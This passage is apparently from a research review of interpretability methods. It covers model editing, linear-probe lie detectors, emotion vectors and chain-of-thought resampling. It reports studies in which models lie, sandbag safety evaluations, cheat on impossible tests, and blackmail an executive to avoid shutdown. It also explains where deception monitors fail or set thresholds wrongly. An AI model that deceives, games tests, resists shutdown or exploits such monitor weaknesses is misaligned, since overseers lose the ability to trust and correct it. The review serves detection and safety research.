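|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 66.6% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 53.0% | 1.9% |
| OVERTONE | 99.6% | 56.4% | 1.8% |
| KLOD | 99.6% | 48.0% | 44.8% |

Although the last column still relies on supplied tokens, LocFT-BF's results show that a successful edit may reveal little about where a fact is stored. The model wrote almost every new answer correctly, but its predictions on unrelated prompts changed almost completely. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests edited models with negated statements and fact-checking questions, and concludes that many edits work through shortcuts that don't depend on the meaning of the new fact.

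A failed edit is just as hard to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the right place and made a poor change there. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this in *EtCon*. They let Llama-3-8B-Instruct write until it stopped and had a judge score the answers. They then trained it further on its own answers, rewarding those that were accurate, concise and consistent. This training raised success on ZsRE from 16.6% to 62.9% in the model edited with FT-M and from 18.7% to 50.4% in the one edited with AlphaEdit, but only from 2.8% to 5.2% in an unedited model.

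Li and colleagues infer that the edits had stored facts that the model failed to use when writing. The unedited model may instead have given the new answers so rarely that the training had almost nothing to reward. Either way, the original 16.6% is poor evidence that FT-M changed the wrong layers, because further training made many of the edits usable. The later 62.9% doesn't show that FT-M changed the right ones, since the further training also changed the model.

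## Linear probes read while the model writes its own text

Bianco and Shiller used their linear probes on fixed prompts that asked for a single digit, but a probe monitoring a model in use has to work on hundreds of tokens that nobody chose in advance. Most of the evidence on whether probes can do this comes from lie detection, where researchers train probes to distinguish a model's dishonest answers from its honest ones.

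### From supplied facts to written lies

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe on text they supplied to Llama-3.3-70B. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reused the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* and call the result an instruction-pair probe. Each example has two copies, and the model is told to pretend to be an honest person in one and a deceptive person in the other. Both copies continue with the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as if the model had written it. A linear classifier learns to predict from the residual stream which instruction preceded the statement. Training leaves out the last five tokens, so most of the activations come from before it is clear whether the statement is true.

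Llama wrote the test responses itself, concealing insider trading in some and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations in others. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of replies in unrelated chats. This is good evidence that a direction found in supplied text can also work on text the model writes. But the safety evaluations were multiple choice, so that part of the test was close to forced choice.

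The probe may not have detected anything a careful reader would miss. In Apollo Research's summary of the same work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), GPT-4o did about as well using only the transcripts. The probe also gave much lower scores to unrelated chat, which suggests that it partly detected text about deception rather than deceptive text. It sometimes flagged a model honestly confessing to an earlier deception.

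### Which tokens to use

For a short factual statement, researchers can use the activation at the last token. In a long response the lie may be a single clause, and they don't know in advance where it will be. The usual solution is to score every token and take the average:

score = (1/n) Σₜ (w · hₜ + b),

where hₜ is the residual stream at token t, w and b are the probe's weights and offset, and n is the number of tokens in the response.

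Averaging a probe's scores over a whole reply can hide a short lie. Suppose a probe scores +5 on each of the 10 tokens of a false claim and −1 on every other token. The average is +2 for a 20-token reply but −0.7 for a 200-token reply with the same claim. Apollo Research lists this among the probe's common failures, where the scores for individual tokens look reasonable but the average is wrong. Taking the highest score instead would catch the claim, but a long honest reply would have more chances to produce a false positive.

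Another option is to ask the model about its response afterwards. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds the question "did you lie in the last message?" and trains a probe on the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer. This Did-You-Lie probe reads a single known position, as in a forced-choice test, but the model wrote the response it is being asked about.

The choice of tokens may matter less than the choice of training instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while the choice among five sets of tokens explained 0.6%. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were nearly the same. None of the five sets included the answer to a follow-up question, though, so the comparison doesn't cover the Did-You-Lie approach.

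### Where to set the threshold

Besides ranking responses well, a monitor needs a threshold score above which it flags a response. Cooney and colleagues found that the code released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set this threshold incorrectly. It should have used the score that 1% of ordinary chat replies exceed, but it pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. After Cooney and colleagues corrected the error, the share of deceptive responses caught fell from 96% to 73.2% on a role-playing dataset, the only one for which they give a corrected figure.

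The direction of the change is surprising. Averages usually vary less than single tokens, so the token-based threshold should be too strict. Short replies could explain the change. Suppose 98 honest replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 4. Only 10 of the 19,610 tokens score above 0, so the token-based threshold is 0 and flags 2% of replies. To flag no more than 1%, the threshold has to be at least 4, which will make the probe miss more lies.

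A probe with a high AUC can still miss most deceptive text when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements on records of Gemini carrying out tasks with software tools. The AUC was 0.979, but the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive records when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's text, so the result measures how well one model's activations can be used to detect deception in another model's writing.

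The choice of honest text used to set the threshold also matters, because lies are easier to tell apart from unrelated chat than from honest answers to the same kinds of question. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers within each dataset. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

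### How to label what the model wrote

Researchers know which supplied statements are false, but when the model writes its own answer, they have to judge whether the answer is false and whether the model "believed" otherwise. The usual evidence for such a belief is that the model answers correctly when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie.

These labels can be unreliable. Cooney and colleagues checked a dataset in which Llama-3.3-70B answered multiple-choice questions correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly in harmful ones. A second model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If the second model was right each time, even a perfect detector would seem to miss about a third of the lies.

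Role-play is harder still, because a model playing a flat-earther is doing what the user asked. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They collected 8,916 one-sentence answers from three models, half written as an ordinary assistant and half in the role of someone who denies basic facts.

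As written, all of the false answers and none of the true ones come after a role-play prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the prompt. To remove this shortcut, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same role-play prompt. In another test, only the wrong answer complied with a formatting instruction. The table gives AUCs for five probes on Llama-3.3-70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank lies as more truthful than true answers.

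| Probe | Answers as written | Same role-play prompt | Right answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Trained on simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Trained on true and false replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The second column shows that two of the five probes depended heavily on the prompt or on something related to it, although the first column alone would suggest that all five work on text the model wrote. The new probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because its training data included examples where the prompt demanded a wrong answer. Its score of 0.976 on role-play, which it never saw in training, is better evidence that it works.

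Removing the shortcut introduces a confound, however. The true answer is off-policy after a role-play prompt, so a probe could fail on it simply because the text is improbable. When the researchers made false answers more probable than true ones, the instruction-pair probe did worse than chance (0.399), but the Did-You-Lie probe scored 1.000. Improbable text therefore can't easily explain the Did-You-Lie probe's failure.

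Al Zami and colleagues matched lies and honest replies word for word, using only text the model had generated itself. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models and fine-tuned versions of them. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. Llama wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly, so a probe can't separate these replies by their wording, although the questions still differ. In the full dataset, checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations.

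Al Zami and colleagues applied this check to directions built from role-play. These are related to the persona vectors that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, which represent character traits as directions in activation space. Al Zami and colleagues had each model answer questions as various deceptive and honest characters, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. In three of the four models, their main version ranked lies across Liars' Bench better than probes trained on a single dataset. But on identically worded denials in Llama and Qwen, the three main versions did no better than random directions might, so they had mostly tracked the wording of the replies.

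### New kinds of lies

Instruction-pair probes often fail on lies unlike those in the original tests. Natarajan and colleagues tested one on ten datasets of responses written by Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUC was 0.689, and its AUC was 0.374 on lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. When they trained a separate probe on part of each dataset, the AUC on the rest was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. The activations therefore had enough information to separate the responses, but the original probe used the wrong direction. Some of the near-perfect scores could come from dataset-specific shortcuts, such as differences in the prompts.

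On the harmful-knowledge questions in Liars' Bench, an instruction-pair probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues found that a similar probe at the middle layer ranked the responses well but detected none of the lies at the threshold set on unrelated chat.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred between five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies and lies told when the model was expected to say something false. A probe trained only on these expected lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on the other types. Training on all the types together worked well on all of them, so a broader direction may exist, though this doesn't test a kind of lie that is missing from the training data.

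Lies that come from training are harder to detect than lies that come from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to produce 13 versions with hidden behaviours. One version reasoned that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The table compares these models with prompted lying in the original models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so guessing gives 0.5.

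| Probe | Balanced accuracy: prompted | Balanced accuracy: trained | AUC: prompted | AUC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The two probes ranked the trained models' answers equally well, so the difference in balanced accuracy comes from where their thresholds fell. On an ordinary Qwen model prompted to hide the user's gender, the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 and the instruction-pair probe's was 0.5. This suggests that fine-tuning disrupted the Did-You-Lie probe, while the instruction-pair probe could not detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning.

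### Detectors trained on the models' own lies

Training on supplied text might have caused some of these failures. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues therefore trained detectors on lies that models had produced themselves (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026). They created 12 situations that encourage lying, such as a threat to shut the model down if it plays chess too well, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. GPT-5 then checked the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

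Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as lie detectors instead of using linear probes. Each model read a transcript and answered with one token, A if the transcript contained a lie and B if it did not. The researchers trained the models on half of the lie types and held out the rest. On the types used in training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types it stayed at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

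On-policy training data was therefore not enough to make the detectors transfer. It might still help, but Hopkins and colleagues did not test this by comparing them with otherwise identical detectors trained on supplied lies. The familiar lies may also have been too easy to detect. In one published example, the honest answer is the single word "Yes" and the lie is a paragraph written under a different prompt. A detector could separate such pairs by length or prompt, which would not help with a new type of lie. Detectors did seem to transfer better between lies that were similar on the surface. Training on one kind of false denial of ability helped to detect deliberately weak chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

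Without fine-tuning, models detected lies better when asked about "the assistant" in a transcript than when asked "Did you lie?". Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character. But the basic self-report prompt allowed only a one-letter answer, whereas the third-person prompt let the model write out its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 100. A second pair of prompts both allowed reasoning, but the answer was still a letter in one and a score in the other. The third-person prompt's advantage could come from the answer format as much as from the change of person.

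### Readings taken before the response

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also took readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it wrote anything and tested whether the readings predicted the text that followed. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and averaged the residual stream over each emotion's stories. They then subtracted the average for all emotions and removed directions common in neutral text to get a vector for each emotion.

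The reading at the last token before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the average reading over the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for the reading at the end of the user's message. The model therefore seems to prepare the tone of its reply before writing it, but the test used only eight prompts and very short continuations. It also compared the vectors' readings with each other rather than with a judgment of the text. If some vectors score high in every reply, that alone would raise the correlation, and the "loving" vector did rise before all eight replies.

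A second test used a fictional scenario in which Claude can stop an executive from restricting it by threatening to reveal his affair. Across six versions of the prompt, with 50 responses each, Claude blackmailed the executive more often when the "desperate" reading before the response was higher. The correlation rests on only six prompts, so it is weak evidence that one causes the other.

Steering gives stronger evidence, and Sofroniew and colleagues tried it in both answer formats. In the forced-choice test, they asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer and compared the logits of "A" and "B". They used all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, so each activity appeared equally often under each letter. They then calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, from the results. Adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens describing an activity raised its rating by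 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gained 212 points would be preferred to a previously equal one about 77% of the time.

The effects were also large in long responses. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of unsteered responses to one version of the scenario. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero. On seven programming tasks with impossible tests, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. In one example, the steered model cheated but its text showed no sign of desperation, so a judge looking for emotional language would have missed the vector's influence. Adding "loving" made the model more sycophantic,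 while subtracting it made the model harsher.

The same set of vectors thus affected both forced choices and long responses, but the steering was applied differently in each. The forced-choice steering was ten times as strong as the steering that produced 72% blackmail, and it covered only the tokens describing the activities. Preferences broadly followed whether an emotion was pleasant, but adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the forced-choice results would not have predicted which emotions mattered in the longer task.

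Strong steering could also change the kind of misbehaviour. Blackmail peaked at a low strength of "angry" steering and then declined, because at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat. A safety score that counted only blackmail would have improved as a result.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the first part of this work in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors matched human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, close to Claude's 0.81. But the match was strongest at different depths, and a second axis, for how intense an emotion is, depended on the stories. In Apertus, its correlation with human ratings was at most 0.17 with the model's own stories and 0.45 with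 Gemma's, so a model's own text isn't always the best source for a vector. They used only fixed stories and did no steering, so their results support the way the emotions are arranged but not the effects on what a model writes.

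## Chains of thought: inserted sentences compared with resampled ones

Probes and emotion vectors work on a model's activations, but researchers can also directly edit the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. In an early example, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues added mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the model's predictions changed. If such an edit has no effect, the step may not matter, or the model may have ignored or corrected a sentence it would never have written itself.

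### One transcript out of many

Under sampling, a model can write a vast number of different chains of thought for the same prompt. If x is the prompt, c a chain of thought and a an answer, then

P(a | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(a | x, c).

The effect of a step in a chain of thought depends on what the model might write after it and what it might have written instead. This effect can't be measured from a single forward pass, which gives only the distribution of the next token, or from a single transcript, which shows only one chain of thought.

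Resampling estimates this effect. The researcher keeps the text up to some point, has the model write many continuations from there, and counts the outcomes. If S₁, …, Sᵢ are the sentences so far, the effect of sentence i on answer a is

P(a | x, S₁, …, Sᵢ) − P(a | x, S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁).

Continuations that start just after the sentence give the first term, and continuations that start just before it give the second. The result can differ greatly from a simple correlation. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a model decide whether to interview job candidates. Of the transcripts containing "Therefore, the answer is no", 99% ended in a no, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer.

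The method needs many samples. Even when each rate comes from 100 continuations, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled at every token to look for single tokens that sharply change the outcome. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) found that with few samples, most of the variation between neighbouring steps was noise, while with hundreds, the outcome probabilities changed smoothly except at a few forks.

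### Ideas that come back after removal

Macar and colleagues' main experiment used a version of the blackmail scenario that Sofroniew and colleagues tested on Claude. In this version, the executive who is having the affair plans to wipe the AI assistant at 5 pm. The experiment covered four reasoning models, which were a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown.

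They measured a sentence's importance by comparing the outcomes when the model kept the sentence with the outcomes when it wrote something different in its place:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(outcome | Sᵢ replaced) ‖ p(outcome | Sᵢ kept)].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions match. If replacing a sentence lowers the blackmail rate from 80% to 60%, the sentence's importance is about 0.10. If the rate falls only to 77.5%, the importance is about 0.002.

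This measure can miss an important idea if the model states it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore also measure resilience, the number of rounds of resampling that an idea survives. They resample from the sentence's position and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning. If it is close enough, they resample again from there, and repeat until no close match appears. A second version of the importance measure uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

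Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient type of sentence in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance by the second measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences describing a plan for the blackmail had more effect, partly because of how the measure works. A continuation that ends in blackmail usually contains a plan to commit it, so excluding every continuation with such a plan also excludes most of the blackmail.

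The finding that self-preservation statements have little importance doesn't have this problem, because a model can blackmail someone without mentioning its own survival. But removing the statement leaves the threat of shutdown in the prompt, and the model may represent that threat internally without writing about it. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this. Steering Claude with the "desperate" vector made it blackmail much more often, so an internal state can affect behavior even if the sentences that seem to express it don't.

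### Inserted and resampled sentences

The same study tested whether an added sentence could deter the model from blackmail or, in a second scenario, from whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the plan. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, written by other models or taken from the same model's other transcripts. For the on-policy version, the model wrote many candidates for the next sentence, and the researchers compared embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) to select those with the intended meaning.

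Inserted off-policy sentences usually barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour.

The immediate effects differed much less. Macar and colleagues compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it and recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The table omits the middle category. It also includes results from a similar test on maths problems.

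| Source of sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other transcript | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
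| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than inserted ones, too little to explain the difference in outcomes. The model may have returned to its original plan later in the text. A change of plan can also be irrelevant to the outcome or make it no better. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model considered reporting the executive's behaviour to others so that they would remove him. This counted as a change of plan, but the new plan still exploited the affair.

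In maths, handwritten sentences changed the plan most often and resampled ones were ignored most often, possibly because doubts that arise naturally in a solution are routine checks that seldom lead anywhere new. Resampled sentences still scored highest on a separate measure of the size of the local change, at 3.84 out of 5 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. The advantage of resampling in the blackmail scenario doesn't clearly extend to maths, and Macar and colleagues suggest that it may depend on the domain.

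### What could explain the gap

An unaltered model computes its next token only from the text so far, so the same sentence in the same place gives the same distribution of continuations whether the model or a researcher wrote it. The resampled sentences must have worked better because they differed from the inserted ones in more than how likely the model was to write them.

The resampled sentences were often more specific than the inserted ones. In one transcript, the model speculated that the executive's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds directly to that idea, while the off-policy alternatives included "But I'm not sure". Selecting sentences by embedding similarity doesn't ensure that they are equally specific or forceful. Sentences from the same model's other transcripts also had little effect, so matching the model's style was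 not enough.

The choice of positions could also have favoured resampling, but it can't explain the whole gap. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences at the five most important positions in each transcript, which are by definition places where resampling had changed the outcome. They found a similar pattern when they used random positions.

Some of the most extreme results could come from small samples. If the model seldom raises an ethical concern at a given point, few candidates will pass the filter. In the maths test, the standard error was three times as large for resampled sentences as for the others, which suggests roughly a ninth as many observations.

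Low probability alone is a poor explanation for why off-policy sentences have weak effects. Sentences that an AI agent constructed using the model's token probabilities were still less effective than resampled ones. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, also found very large effects from handwritten text. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into the reasoning a decision to leave out an obvious choice. The table shows how often the models still included it.

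| Model | No insertion | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

The plausible reason for omitting Einstein was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and the extreme one was that he was human and the model hated humans. DeepSeek-R1 followed the extreme reason more often, though it would presumably be less likely to write that reason itself. These insertions specified exactly what the model should do, whereas the model can continue as before after "But I'm not sure".

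The models might also have recognised that someone had tampered with their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in four recent models. Even when warned that their reasoning might have been altered, the models detected changes only slightly better than chance, and did no better on their own reasoning than on another model's. A model could still react to an odd sentence without being able to report the edit.

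The evidence supports resampling as a better way to estimate the effects of a model's own reasoning steps, but it doesn't establish that sentences work better because they are on-policy. A cleaner test would reword each resampled sentence in a way the model would rarely choose, without changing its meaning or specificity, and insert the reworded version in the same place.

### Recovery from altered reasoning

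In maths, models can often reach the right answer after quite severe changes to their reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine models on 600 maths problems that all nine had solved. They altered each chain of thought in seven ways at five points and sampled eight continuations each time. The changes included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact and the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. In most cases, for nearly every problem, at least five of the eight continuations were correct. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well.

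This is direct evidence of the self-recovery that exposure-bias researchers debated, but recovering required more reasoning. Inserting the Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model, which a test that scored only the final answer would not detect.

The models often responded to an insertion by expressing doubt. After the Wikipedia paragraph, one wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem. In unaltered chains of thought, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate rose after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences.

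Von Recum and colleagues tested whether doubt helps a model recover by adding "Wait" after the altered text in logic problems. When the alteration was unrelated reasoning a tenth of the way through, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems with mostly correct answers by 20.5 percentage points on average. For the other alterations at that point, the gain was at most about 3 points. Doubt can therefore help a model leave the wrong topic, but there is much less evidence that it causes recovery in general.

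Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than the other changes, even though it preserved the meaning. It reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 7% before the cut, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of sentences after it. In most models, the reasoning also became shorter. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because paraphrasing rewrote all the reasoning up to the cut while the other changes affected only the last step. But it shows that off-policy text can have a larger effect than a blatant error if it changes how the model continues to reason.

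Redundancy also helps models recover. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted, paraphrased or replaced single steps and left the rest of the reasoning in place. The three changes led to highly correlated outcomes, probably because the model could get the answer from the other steps. A blackmail decision has no correct answer that a model can check its reasoning against, so recovery rates in maths are a poor guide to how often a model will return to a harmful plan.

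### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Resampling can also show whether reasoning carries information it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points, based on 100 answers with the hint and 100 without. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

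They then cut this reasoning after each sentence in turn, placed the first part after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The hint could therefore affect the continuations only through the transplanted text. The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they included more sentences, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint than without one.

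Some of this rise would occur without any hint. Suppose a model answers B in 20% of ordinary attempts, and a researcher selects a transcript that ended in B. Resampling from the start gives B 20% of the time, and resampling from the end gives it nearly every time, so the rate must rise in between. To isolate the hint's effect, the researcher would need to compare hinted transcripts with unhinted ones that reached the same answer. The transplant does show that the unhinted model often continues the biased reasoning instead of rejecting it.

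Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) acknowledge that their study, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, lacks this control. They applied the method to 40 medical transcripts from the same model, half with fabricated evidence for a wrong answer and half with only an assertion that the wrong answer was right. The wrong answer reached 50% probability about 35% of the way through the reasoning with fabricated evidence, and 72% of the way through with an assertion. This suggests that evidence affects the reasoning earlier, but the late rise after an assertion could partly reflect when models normally settle on an answer.

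A hint can also affect the answer without changing the written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates this direct effect from the effect that passes through the reasoning. The direct effect was generally larger for a hint in metadata, while the effect through the reasoning was generally larger for a hint that used black squares. A transplant measures only the effect of the text, so it would miss much of the metadata hint's influence.

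### Combining resampling with activation patching

Resampling identifies influential text but not the components inside the model that produce or use it. Activation patching could help to find them, especially since the transplanted reasoning is identical with and without the hint, so its tokens line up. A combined experiment could work as follows:

1. Run the model on the same partial reasoning after both prompts.
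2. In the run without the hint, replace an activation at one sentence with its value from the hinted run.
3. Sample many continuations with and without the patch, and compare how often they reach the hinted answer.
4. Give the text of the patched continuations, cut before the final answer, to the unpatched model to see how much of the effect the words carry.

Researchers have tried parts of this design. Ma and Rui patched activations and sampled the rest of a couplet, but they did not study chains of thought. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) copied attention-head outputs from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. They used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 32 maths problems. Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but patching sets of heads moved the next-token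 distribution towards the one with reasoning. Each patching test was a single forward pass at the answer position, so the patch could not change any reasoning.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, did something close to the fourth step. They steered models towards positive or negative feelings while the models wrote about one of two imaginary zones, then turned the steering off and asked the models to choose a zone. They also reprocessed the same text without steering to measure how much of the effect came from the words. In five of seven models, the original cache had a robust effect beyond that of the words. But the experiment measured the margin between the two zones' names, so it ended in a forced choice.

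The closest experiment to the full design is in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). They steered Llama-3.2-3B towards a chosen answer from each token of a chain of thought and sampled ten continuations each time. In one problem, steering worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", which committed it to a wrong answer. After that, steering barely worked. Across positions, steering success correlated with the probability that the unsteered model would still reach the chosen answer (0.57). This suggests that the same internal change can succeed or fail depending on what the model has already written. But the study used only four problems. It also kept steering at every new token, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an activation at one step.

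None of these studies patched an activation at one step of a chain of thought and then resampled the reasoning that followed. One obstacle is the amount of computation, since testing 1,000 attention heads at each of 100 sentences, with 100 continuations per test, would take 10 million continuations. Researchers could first select promising heads with a score that takes less computation, calculated on stored text, as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did, and then resample only for those heads. Bigelow and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by pooling results from neighbouring positions, which made 30 samples about as accurate as 100. But at the largest forks, where a patch would be most informative, pooling was slightly worse than the raw counts.
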